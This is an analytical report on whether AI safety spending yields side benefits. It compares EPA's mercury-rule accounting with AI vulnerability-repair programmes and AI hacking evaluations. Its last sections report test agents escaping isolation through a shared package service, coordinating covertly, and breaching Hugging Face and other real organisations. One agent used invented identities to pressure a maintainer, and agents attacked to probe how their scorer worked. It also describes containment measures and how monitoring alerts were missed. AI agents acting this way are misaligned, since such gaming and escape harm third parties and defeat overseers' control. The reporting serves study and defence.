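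To calculate the particle benefits, EPA first modelled the electricity industry with and without the rule, and estimated that the rule would cut sulphur dioxide emissions from 3.4 million to 2.1 million tons a year. It then used earlier air quality modelling to estimate the health effect of each ton. It estimated that the rule would avoid 4,200 deaths a year based on one long-running study of pollution and mortality, and 11,000 based on another, which explains most of the gap between $37 billion and $90 billion.

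EPA put a dollar value on avoided deaths using the "value of a statistical life", which is based on what people will pay for small reductions in risk. In Hubbell and Krupnick's example, if people pay an average of $10 to lower their risk of death by 1 in 100,000, the value is $1 million. EPA's figures work out at about $8 million per death. At that value, the rule would need to avoid about 1,200 deaths a year to cover its cost, less than a third of the agency's lower estimate.

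Even these benefits were quite uncertain. The 95 percent confidence intervals ran from $3.2 billion to $110 billion for the lower estimate and from $8 billion to $260 billion for the higher one, so both included values below the cost. EPA also assumed that all fine particles are equally deadly, whatever they are made of, and that a given reduction in pollution has the same effect in clean air as in dirty air. The second assumption mattered a great deal because only 11 percent of the avoided deaths in the higher estimate were in places at least as polluted as the cleanest place measured in the study behind it. For the lower estimate, the share was 73 percent.

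### From the Supreme Court to the 2026 change

By law, EPA must regulate toxic emissions from power plants if doing so is "appropriate and necessary". EPA decided that it was without considering cost, and 23 states and many industry groups challenged the decision in court. In Michigan v. EPA, the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 in June 2015 that ignoring cost was unreasonable (SCOTUSblog, *Michigan v. Environmental Protection Agency*).

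Justice Antonin Scalia's majority opinion compared the $9.6 billion cost with the $4 million to $6 million of mercury benefits. Legal Planet's *MATS Rules Declared Invalid in Michigan v. EPA, 5-4* (2015) calls him "highly dismissive" of the co-benefits. But the Court did not decide whether EPA could count them. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *The Supreme Court Holds Unlawful EPA's Mercury and Air Toxics Standards*, the ruling did not require a particular kind of cost analysis or limit EPA to direct benefits.

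The standards stayed in force while EPA reconsidered, and in 2016 it again concluded that they were justified. *Final Determination from EPA*, by the Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group that supports the standards, notes that major power companies had by then cut their estimates of compliance costs. Those cuts are a reminder that the cost of a rule is also a forecast.

The first Trump administration reversed the conclusion in 2020. EPA's memo *Compliance Cost, HAP Benefits, and Ancillary Co-Pollutant Benefits* (2020) drew on the 2011 analysis and separated the benefits of cutting hazardous air pollutants (HAP) from those of cutting other pollutants. The agency then argued that the benefits of cutting other pollutants should not count towards the decision. Because the cost far exceeded the mercury benefits that had been given a dollar value, the agency found that regulation was not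 "appropriate and necessary", but it left the emission limits in place.

In 2023, under President Biden, EPA restored the earlier finding. This time it gave more weight to the harms of toxic pollution that it could not express in dollars. It concluded that reducing those harms justified the rule even without the benefits of reducing particles, which it treated as further support. Both administrations had the same small dollar figure for mercury, and much of their disagreement was about how much weight to give harms without one.

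The second Trump administration's approach has been less consistent. In January 2025, the White House's executive order *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025) restored the 2003 version of Circular A-4, the federal government's instructions for analysing regulations, which tells agencies to consider "any important ancillary benefits and countervailing risks". A year later, EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026) dates the change to 12 January 2026, when EPA published its analysis of a rule for gas turbines. According to an internal email described in The New York Times' *E.P.A. to Stop Considering Lives Saved by Limiting Air Pollution* (2026), the change applies to every proposal from the agency's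 air office.

The 2020 decision excluded particle reductions that were a side effect of a rule about something else. The new policy also covers rules aimed at the particles themselves. EPA says its earlier figures gave the public a false sense of precision. A spokesperson told Axios (*The fallout from EPA's pollution shift*, 2026) that leaving out a dollar value does not mean ignoring health, and the agency has promised to resume assigning dollar values once its models are good enough.

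Hubbell and Krupnick, economists at the research institute Resources for the Future, reply that EPA has published confidence intervals and alternative estimates for decades, and that expert panels repeatedly approved its methods. Hubbell is defending his own work, since he led the team that built the agency's software for estimating health benefits. But they make a strong point about costs. The turbine analysis still gives costs in dollars, with only six lines on their uncertainty. When a policy's costs are given a number but its benefits are not, officials can easily end up treating the benefits as zero.

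### Should a rule's own target carry it?

Hubbell and Krupnick title their section on co-benefits "No Co-benefits—Only Benefits". People who avoid a heart attack benefit equally whether the rule that protected them was aimed at mercury or soot. Hubbell and Krupnick cite the American speed limit of 55 miles per hour, which Congress introduced in 1974 to save fuel but which also reduced road deaths. An analysis that left out the lives saved would have undervalued the law.

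By the same reasoning, analysts must also count side harms, and some critics agree on this point. In *OMB Circular A-4 Leaves Out Most of the Regulatory Costberg*, a sharp attack on federal regulation, Crews (2023) asks officials to pay attention to "co-costs" as well as co-benefits.

Opponents of counting the fine particles also make a legal argument, which Perkins describes in *The Case for Co-Benefits*, though he defends the practice. Congress dealt with mercury and other toxic substances in one section of the Clean Air Act and with fine particles in another. If EPA can justify almost any mercury limit by the fine particles it removes, they argue, the agency can use the mercury section to regulate those particles and avoid the restrictions Congress placed on its power to do so.

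In a letter enclosing studies that a power industry group had paid for, the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth complains that EPA claims benefits from reducing particles, which other parts of the law already regulate. It adds that in some cases these were the only benefits the agency had quantified. Part of this complaint is about the baseline, since a reduction that a national air quality standard would have forced anyway should not be credited to the mercury rule.

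However, much of the mercury rule's particle benefit came from places that already met the national standard, which would not have forced any further reduction there. This benefit is therefore more likely to be additional, meaning that it would not have happened without the rule. The health effect is also less certain, because EPA had less confidence in its estimates at low levels of pollution.

Critics can also argue that if nearly all of the benefit comes from reducing particles, the government should regulate particles directly. A direct rule might remove the same soot for less money, since power companies would no longer have to buy equipment designed for mercury. The 2011 figures can't settle this because they compare the mercury rule with having no rule. Even with benefits nine times its cost, the mercury rule would be the worse choice if a particle rule could achieve the same benefits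 for half the cost.

The economists are right that the total should include all real effects, whatever an official's motives. But as the critics say, a positive total is a weak reason to choose one policy over another, especially when most of the benefit comes from something the policy was not designed to do.

Whichever side is right, the public should be able to see where the benefits come from. EPA's *Benefits and Costs of Cleaning Up Toxic Air Pollution from Power Plants* (2015), a fact sheet on the mercury rule, leads with thousands of lives saved and more than 100,000 heart and asthma attacks prevented. Nearly all of these benefits come from cuts in fine particles, but a reader could easily credit them to cuts in mercury.

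### What carries over to AI safety

The accounting used for air pollution rules applies to AI safety spending with little change. Side harms, including the harm from any safety research that makes AI systems more powerful, should be counted along with side benefits. A funder who relies on co-benefits should report them separately, so that donors can see how much of the case for the spending depends on AGI.

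The legal objection mostly doesn't apply to a private foundation, because no law like the Clean Air Act specifies which problem it must solve. It could apply to a public body whose budget has a stated purpose. The objection about direct regulation still applies in full. If most of a safety grant's value comes from better hospital security, the obvious alternative is to fund hospital security directly.

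The comparison between AI safety and air pollution rules fails on measurement. Hubbell and Krupnick say that federal science agencies have spent hundreds of millions of dollars since 1997 studying the link between fine particles and health. This research gave EPA a dose-response relation, an estimate of how much the risk of death changes with exposure. AI safety has no equivalent estimate. Researchers rarely measure the side effects of safety work, and nobody can say how many break-ins another $1 million of research on containing AI agents would prevent.

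To estimate the benefits of a grant for a tool that finds software flaws, an analyst would have to estimate how many flaws it finds that nobody else would have found soon, what share of them gets repaired, how many of the repaired flaws criminals would have exploited, and how much damage each attack would have done. These estimates are multiplied together, so if each could be three times too high, the result could be 81 times too high. EPA had far better data, and its confidence intervals still ran from $3.2 billion to $260 billion.

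AI safety research is also less directly linked to its side benefits than pollution control is. A device that captures mercury also removes soot whenever the plant runs it, even if nobody is trying to reduce soot. A paper on containing AI agents has a side benefit only if somebody reads it, builds the method into a product and persuades companies to use it. Some AI companies might have developed the method anyway.

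Finally, unlike soot, criminals adapt to the defenses used against them. If one hospital's software has been repaired, they may attack another hospital instead. The first hospital's records would then show a clear benefit, even though total damage had hardly changed.

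## Finding and repairing software flaws with AI

Premise 2, that some AI safety work reduces harms that do not depend on AGI, looks easiest to defend in software security. In 2026 AI models found tens of thousands of suspected flaws in software, including software that banks, hospitals and power companies rely on. Repairing these flaws would be valuable even without AGI. It is much less clear how many have been repaired, and whether AI safety work deserves the credit.

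### From a flaw to a breach

A software flaw is a mistake in a program. Many flaws are only annoying, such as one that freezes a window, but some let an outsider read private files or take control of the computer. An attacker who learns of such a flaw writes an exploit, which is code or input that uses the flaw, and then looks for computers that still run the flawed version.

Defenders have to find the flaw, confirm that it is real, write a repair (a "patch"), test it and install it on every machine. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes how this works for the Chrome browser and where AI helps:

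- **Finding.** AI agents read the code and look for mistakes. One that Google built in early 2026 found a flaw that had been in Chrome for more than 13 years. Google also still relies on "fuzzing", in which a computer feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs until something breaks.
- **Confirming.** Staff used to spend 5 to 30 minutes or more on each report. Automated checks now discard spam and duplicates, reproduce the fault and pass it to the right developer. Google estimates that this saves hundreds of hours a month.
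- **Writing the repair.** One agent drafts several repairs and another picks the best.
- **Testing.** Further agents write tests, which can save weeks of work, and a developer reviews the result.
- **Installing.** Chrome downloads updates by itself, but a repair takes effect only when the user restarts the browser.

Google now takes one or two days to confirm a flaw in Chrome and to write, test and release a repair. The wait for users to restart the browser can be longer, and AI has barely shortened it. This wait is risky because Chrome's code is public, so attackers can study a repair, work out which flaw it fixes and attack people who haven't installed it yet. Releasing a repair can therefore briefly increase the danger to those people.

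### Four programmes

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, a health research agency. Forty-two teams competed and seven reached the final, according to *SoK* (2026), a scholarly review of the contest. Each finalist built a system that had to find and repair flaws without human help. The organisers planted 63 flaws in real open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems together found 54 of the planted flaws (86 percent) and repaired 43 (68 percent). In the semifinal a year earlier, the figures were 37 and 25 percent.

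The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. They produced 11 repairs for the 12 flaws in Java code but none for the six in C code, CyberScoop reported. This was a serious gap because Linux and much other basic software are written in C, but it has since narrowed. In *From Finding to Fixing*, Kilian and Ingram (2026) announced that Google would attach AI-written repairs to its reports of memory errors in C and C++ projects.

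The seven teams in DARPA's AIxCC competition spent $359,000 on computing, including $82,000 for language models, or about $6,600 for each of their 54 repairs (43 for planted flaws and 11 for real ones). This is cheap, but it excludes the teams' salaries and $8.5 million in prizes for the top three. DARPA's average of about $152 per task is lower because its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts any successful submission as a task, even a proof that a flaw exists, and the teams were all working on the same flaws.

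The contest applied AI to security and was not AI safety work. DARPA wanted to protect hospitals and utilities, which it would have had reason to do even if nobody had worried about AGI. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each contributed technical help and $350,000 in credits for their models.

Google's own programmes are also uses of AI capability. Its Big Sleep agent looks for unknown flaws and had found 20 in widely used open-source software by August 2025, according to Techzine's *Google’s AI Big Sleep discovers twenty new security vulnerabilities in open source*. Google Cloud believes that another of Big Sleep's discoveries stopped an attack. Google's analysts had signs that attackers were about to use a flaw in the database software SQLite that was known only to the attackers, and Big Sleep helped identify it in time.

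Google's other agent, CodeMender, writes the repairs. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that open-source projects accepted 72 of them in the agent's first six months. The company published that result under the heading "Responsibility & Safety", but Google also makes a browser and has ordinary commercial reasons to fix it. By July 2026, Google was selling CodeMender as a managed service, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent*.

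Anthropic's Project Glasswing is harder to classify. In April 2026 the company gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it withheld from the public because it lacked safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse. Within a month the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two Firefox versions earlier with an older Claude model. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners in June, including suppliers of power, water and health care. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects.

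OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026), announced in June, similarly combines products with restrictions on who may use them. It includes Codex Security, a tool that scans a customer's code and proposes repairs. It also includes a model that refuses fewer security requests, but OpenAI offers this model only to defenders it has verified. A third part, Patch the Planet, pays security experts to work with open-source projects.

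### Why most reported flaws stay open

The latest counts from Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI's *Daybreak* page date from early November 2026. Together with some earlier figures, they suggest that the speed of repair depends heavily on who owns the code:

| Programme | Who makes the repair | Flaws reported | Flaws repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome, two versions (Google, July) | Google's developers | no figure | 1,072 |
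| Claude Security, first three weeks (Anthropic, May) | Companies, in their own code | no figure | over 2,100 |
| Codex Security, since March (OpenAI, June) | Customers | no figure | over 70,000 marked as fixed by reviewers |
| Patch the Planet (OpenAI, November) | Paid experts, with the maintainers' approval | 1,885 | 458 |
| Open-source scans (Anthropic, November) | Maintainers, many of them volunteers | 5,087 | 629 |

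These are all the companies' own figures, and they don't measure quite the same thing. The Codex Security figure may include trivial flaws that customers marked as fixed, while Anthropic prioritises severe ones. OpenAI also claims more than 500,000 further repairs, but these are weaker evidence because software, not a person, judged them complete.

Still, the 1,072 repairs in Chrome were more than Google had made in the previous 23 versions combined. A company can decide to repair its own code right away, but an outsider who finds a flaw in an open-source project has to persuade its maintainers to repair it.

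The backlog of unrepaired flaws in Anthropic's open-source programme has grown. On 22 May its dashboard showed 1,596 reported flaws and 97 repairs, according to *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post to an open-source security mailing list. By 2 November the repaired share had doubled from 6 to 12 percent, but the number of reported flaws with no known repair had tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. The number of suspected flaws was much larger, at 37,966. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 94 percent of those they reviewed.

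The true share of flaws repaired could be somewhat higher. Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and 3,225 of the reports went to them without an outside check, so some will be false alarms that need no repair. Outsiders can't yet verify most of the count. In June the security company VulnCheck found only 27 repaired flaws in Anthropic's public ledger, although Anthropic claimed 88 published advisories. Some gap is normal, since Anthropic keeps the details secret until users have had time to update.

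Maintainers are mostly short of time. OpenAI's June announcement cites research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard, which found that in 94 percent of the widely used open-source projects studied, fewer than ten developers wrote more than 90 percent of the code added in a year. These few people now receive large numbers of machine-written reports, many of them wrong, and some have asked Anthropic to slow down. A ready-made repair does not always help, because somebody still has to check that it works and breaks nothing else. Kilian and Ingram acknowledge that many AI-written repairs take up more of maintainers' time than they save. Google therefore tests each of its repairs first, has engineers review them during the trial phase, and sends none to projects that refuse AI-written code.

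Patch the Planet's own experts confirm each flaw, remove duplicates and test a repair before they approach the maintainers. About 24 percent of the issues it has identified have led to an accepted repair, twice Anthropic's share, though OpenAI's count includes some unconfirmed issues. OpenAI has committed $17 million in credits and direct support to open-source security. If all of it had gone on these 458 repairs, each would have cost about $37,000. The real cost should be lower, because the money also covers other help for maintainers.

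While thousands of reported flaws await repair, funding more scanning mostly lengthens the queue. Donors are more likely to bring an additional benefit by paying people to confirm reports, write repairs and help maintainers review them. Google and others have given $12.5 million to Alpha-Omega, a project that supports maintainers in this way, so some of this money would also arrive without safety funders.

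### Machines that nobody updates

A repair that the maintainers accept may still take years to reach the machines that need it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) uses the term "trailing-edge organizations" for organisations that depend on old software, have too few security staff and install repairs slowly. It argues that this describes most companies, and that forecasts of AI-assisted defence tend to be based on a few well-equipped ones. Semiconductor Engineering's *AIxCC 2025* says that organisations take an average of 252 days to fix a flaw, while attackers take about five days to exploit one. The article gives no source for either number, so they are only a rough guide to the gap.

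Some machines will never receive the repair. The manufacturer of a hospital scanner may have gone out of business, or a water company may be unable to stop its pumps for an update. The owners of such machines can only limit the damage, for example by separating the machines from the internet. Anthropic recommends measures that don't depend on any one repair, such as safer default settings, thorough logs and a second proof of identity at login.

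These ordinary measures also stop attacks that involve no software flaw. RAND's *Tipping the Cyber Balance* (2026) describes a major attack that succeeded because a remote access portal did not require a second proof of identity. Using AI to repair every flaw in the victim's code would not have prevented that attack.

In September OpenAI promised $1 billion to help organisations of this kind. The commitment consists of credits, access and training rather than cash, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks*. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) gives priority to water and electricity suppliers, local governments and small banks, and aims for them to use the full amount within six months. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) describes the recipients as short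 of budget, staff and time. Credits address only the budget shortage, and only for AI. A water company with nobody to install repairs will gain little from a better list of flaws, so the training and hands-on help may be more useful. There is some evidence that the help can work. After attacks on American water systems, OpenAI offered affected states and utilities up to $1 million in credits and assistance, and says they were able to repair flaws without interrupting the water supply.

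### Attackers or defenders

Whether these tools do more good than harm depends partly on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) gives an economic reason to expect attackers to gain more. The best models are expensive to run for long periods, and defenders have to examine everything they own, while an attacker can spend the whole budget on one part.

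A second reason is that expert attackers are scarce. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) argues that it is mainly this shortage that has kept past cyber operations from achieving larger strategic aims, and that AI will ease the shortage.

Defenders have economic advantages too. They can share the cost of a repair, since one fix to a popular piece of software protects every organisation that installs it. They can also scan code before releasing it, so an attacker with an equally good model may find no flaws left to exploit. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* adds that defensive AI systems could share discoveries, and predicts that AI will remove the obvious flaws first. Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, is the most optimistic. He says in Anthropic's *Defense at the pace threats now demand*, "Defenders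 finally have a chance to win, decisively." But Mozilla is close to the best case for defenders, because it controls its own code and updates its users' software automatically.

How much repairs improve security depends largely on how many findable flaws remain. In an invented example, a program has 100 flaws and an attacker's search has a 10 percent chance of finding each one. The attacker is almost certain to find at least one, and repairing 12 of them barely changes this. If the defender repairs 90, the attacker still has a 65 percent chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If the defender repairs 99, the chance falls to 10 percent.

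On these assumptions, a company gains a great deal from repairing nearly all its software flaws but almost nothing from repairing a tenth of them. The example understates the value of partial repair, because a well-protected network may force an attacker to exploit several flaws in a row. But it explains why Mozilla's experience may not apply to a town council.

Most experts who have reviewed whether AI will help attackers or defenders more decline to say which. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says there is no single answer because attackers and defenders have too many different goals. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a review from America's main scientific advisory body, calls the possible changes in the balance significant but difficult to measure. The Academies' summary of that review, *AI will elevate near term cybersecurity risks*,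 predicts more danger in the near term but says defenders may gain an advantage later, because they can see inside their own systems and have AI check them continuously, which attackers would struggle to match.

Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* also predicts early opportunities for attackers and a long-run advantage for defenders, and says the largest organisations have the most to gain. This sequence seems the most plausible, since finding flaws has already become much faster and installing fixes has not. The heads of the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand seem to share this near-term worry. In June 2026 they urged company boards to act within months rather than years, according to Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions*.

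### What the safety work added

Most of the discoveries and repairs in Project Glasswing resulted from a stronger model, so not all 629 open-source repairs should be counted as co-benefits of AI safety work. Mythos Preview found flaws because it was good at reading code. If Anthropic had put it on general sale in April, its partners could still have scanned their software, as could thousands of other defenders, and that might have led to even more repairs.

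A public release of Mythos Preview would also have given the model to attackers on the same day. Safety work prevented this, beginning with tests of how dangerous the model was. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, found that it was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep attacks. Anthropic then held back the public release and gave access first to organisations whose software many others depend on. This put Toner's "adaptation buffer" into practice, and the protection it gives hospitals and banks is a co-benefit.

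The value of this head start is the damage from attacks that it prevents while defenders finish their repairs. Nobody has measured that value, and several things limit it. Anthropic expected in June that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. Its staff say that publicly available models can already find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones. The National Academies concludes that long-term security will depend more on resilience than on restricting access. Restricting access also harms defenders outside the programme, who have to wait for the best tools along with the attackers.

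The repair backlog also reduces the value of the safety work, because holding a model back helps more if defenders use the head start to fix flaws. If a rival releases an unrestricted model after nine months and most of the reported flaws are still open, the delay will have postponed many attacks without preventing them. Paying maintainers to work through the backlog would increase the benefit of the delay.

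The size of the co-benefit also depends on the baseline. Compared with a world in which nobody builds models that can hack, defence programmes partly make up for a danger that AI companies create. OpenAI announced its $1 billion commitment on the day it shipped GPT-6 Astra, which it rates "Critical" on its own scale of hacking ability. A foundation that funds tests or research on staged release can reasonably ignore this danger, because the models would exist without its grant. But an AI company chose to build its model, so when it claims credit for protecting the public, it should subtract the harm that the model makes possible.

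## Testing and containing AI agents, and the breaches the tests caused

Anthropic held back Mythos Preview because tests had shown how well it could hack. Tests like these might help even people who don't care about AGI, who could learn from the results what attackers will soon be able to do. But in 2026, AI agents under test broke into the systems of companies that had no part in the tests. In one case, about 700 agents joined the attack.

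### A simulated attack in 32 steps

A dangerous capability evaluation for hacking often starts with "capture the flag" exercises. The testers hide a piece of data, the flag, in a system with a weakness, and the model has to exploit the weakness to get it. Each exercise tests a narrow skill, but a real attack on a company takes dozens of steps across many machines. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) therefore also builds "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks.

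One of these ranges, The Last Ones, imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert 20 hours. The model usually gets ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens (the word fragments it reads and writes). The testers switch off the developer's filters against hacking to find out what the model can do if someone bypasses those filters.

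The April results below come from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the May results from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), and the July results from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

| Model | Reported in 2026 | Average steps out of 32 | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 16 | none |
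| Claude Mythos Preview | April | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | May | no figure | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May | no figure | 6 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 (open weights) | July | 11 | none reported |
| Kimi K3 (open weights) | July | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Most capable American models | July | 28.5 | up to 7 of 10 |

Scores also depend on how much computing power the tester uses. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the paper that describes the range, found that each tenfold increase in computing power brings a similar gain in performance, with no sign of a plateau.

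The range is easier to attack than a well-run company's network. No staff defend it, the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers made sure that the range can be completed. AISI concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended companies once somebody has given it access to their networks. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends adding active defenders to such tests, and AISI is developing ranges that include them.

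The old tests are becoming too easy. AISI's set of shorter exercises has only six that would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even when limited to 2.5 million tokens.

### What defenders learn from the results

Defenders most need to know how much time they have left to prepare. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task a model could complete reliably was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months, and the next two models it reported on exceeded that trend.

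Defenders also need to know how long an ability takes to spread from closed models to open ones, whose weights anyone can download. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quotes AISI's finding that recent open models match the hacking performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. The gap on the range was even shorter. Mythos Preview appeared in April, and Kimi K3, which its Chinese developer Moonshot AI planned to release openly, completed the same attack in July. Kimi K3 succeeded only once in ten attempts, so it is far from equal to Mythos Preview, but its safeguards did not stop it from trying. In this case, the time before a dangerous ability spreads, which Toner calls the adaptation buffer, may be only a few months.

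The results are less helpful for deciding what to do with those months. AISI advises organisations to install updates, restrict access and keep thorough logs, and points them to Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme that covers such basics. This is good advice, but security experts gave it long before AI models could hack, so the test mainly adds urgency. AISI says its measurements inform government preparations and public advice to businesses, but it doesn't report how many businesses changed anything as a result. A funder would need that number to value the tests as a co-benefit.

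Test results can also serve as evidence for rules. In Just Security, a former State Department official uses the Kimi K3 assessment to argue that the American government should test Chinese models faster. The official writes that CAISI, the American counterpart of AISI, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results then sat in the Commerce Department for months because its leaders could not decide what to do. A delay like that could use up most of the four-to-seven-month buffer.

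### Security practices that could spread

AI companies have to protect themselves against thieves and, increasingly, against their own agents. Protecting a model's weights directly helps outsiders by keeping a model like Mythos Preview away from criminals. But this benefit is temporary, because if open models are only four to seven months behind, most of the extra danger from a stolen model disappears within that time.

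Methods for containing agents could spread more widely, since ordinary businesses now run agents too. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 on the attack on Hugging Face is a good guide to these methods, because several of them failed at once:

- **Isolation** keeps an agent in a closed environment. OpenAI's agents had no direct internet access, but they could use a shared service, Artifactory, that fetched software packages for them, and they turned it into a way out.
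- **Narrow permissions** give each agent only the access its task requires. Many of OpenAI's research jobs shared a single credential for Artifactory, and agents used it to leave messages for one another.
- **Activity logs** let staff see what an agent is doing and stop it. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the attack, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue.

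OpenAI urges every organisation to adopt these practices, which it calls "core security fundamentals". Security engineers worked them out decades ago, so AI safety research deserves little credit when a bank adopts them.

A more original method is to have one AI model check another. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has an "auto-review" mode in which a second model reviews any action that needs special permission and either blocks it or asks the user. OpenAI tested this on a sample of the agents involved in the July attack and found that it would have flagged most of their dangerous actions. Customers can switch auto-review on, so a containment method has at least reached a product that other companies use. AISI has also released parts of its evaluation software for anyone to use.

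Proof that any of this has protected anyone is much harder to find. The incident reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all offer lessons to outsiders, but none names a hospital, bank or utility that adopted a containment practice from an AI company. The best-documented outside benefit was accidental. OpenAI's agents found previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, which other companies also use. OpenAI reported the flaws to Artifactory's maker, JFrog, and helped check the fixes.

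### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must write a working exploit for a given software flaw. OpenAI later found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and some of them are probably impossible. Agents stuck on such tasks began looking for other ways to pass.

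Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the agents' behavior for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work alone then found each other through Artifactory and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

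Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran their own commands on 41 of the server processes that handle Hugging Face's datasets. They copied four private code repositories, read some private data and collected passwords for several internal systems. They also misused an account at a company OpenAI doesn't name and an application belonging to a customer of the cloud provider Modal. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved fairly cautiously. Hugging Face still had to treat the incident as a break-in, and announced it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were involved.

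The two reports disagree about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues say that the agents had worked out within hours how to generate the flags, and attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained by cheating. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never built that check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

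Wijk and colleagues had only six days at OpenAI's offices and relied heavily on AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable", to read over a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators say they noted every removal that was important to their conclusions. They admit they worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. Even so, their account of the agents' motives is more convincing than OpenAI's, because it is based on the agents' own messages and reasoning and explains why the agents kept going after they had the flags.

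OpenAI's report on its own failures is quite damaging to the company. After the alert of 27 June, agents kept control of parts of Artifactory until their activity made it crash on 4 July. Staff then found an intruder with administrator access, rebuilt the service and restarted the hacking tests on 7 July. Agents regained internet access the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises this as several missed warnings, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

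### Breaches at Anthropic and AISI

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six, or about one in 23,500, in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation. The break-ins affected three organisations, and the earliest happened in April.

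The breaches happened because the test machines, which an outside testing company called Irregular had set up, were connected to the internet. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, and they mostly took real systems for part of the exercise. In one test, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website, and Claude Opus 4.7 reached the company's database, which held several hundred rows of live data. It realised that the company was real and carried on. In another, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, including a security company's scanner. A newer research model stopped its attack once it concluded that the target was real, though it had already broken in.

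Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations when it published the report, and neither had noticed the breach. The models had mostly used simple weaknesses such as poor passwords. Without Anthropic's review, those organisations might never have learned that they were exposed. That is some benefit, but the models broke in without permission, which a security consultant would have asked for first.

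AISI's breach happened because its testers had deliberately left the internet connection on, as was common practice, so that agents could download tools. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs between 25 and 28 July. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and used invented identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused.

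AISI stopped the tests within an hour of the first alert and has found no resulting harm. It had set up some tasks wrongly, so they appeared impossible to complete within the rules, but it also saw this behaviour in runs where the agent had everything it needed. The 8 percent rate is not comparable with Anthropic's lower rate, because AISI counted attempts as well as successful break-ins, and all its runs used a hard challenge with the internet open.

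Another case at OpenAI came to light in early August. Irregular had discovered it, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

### Who should bear the cost

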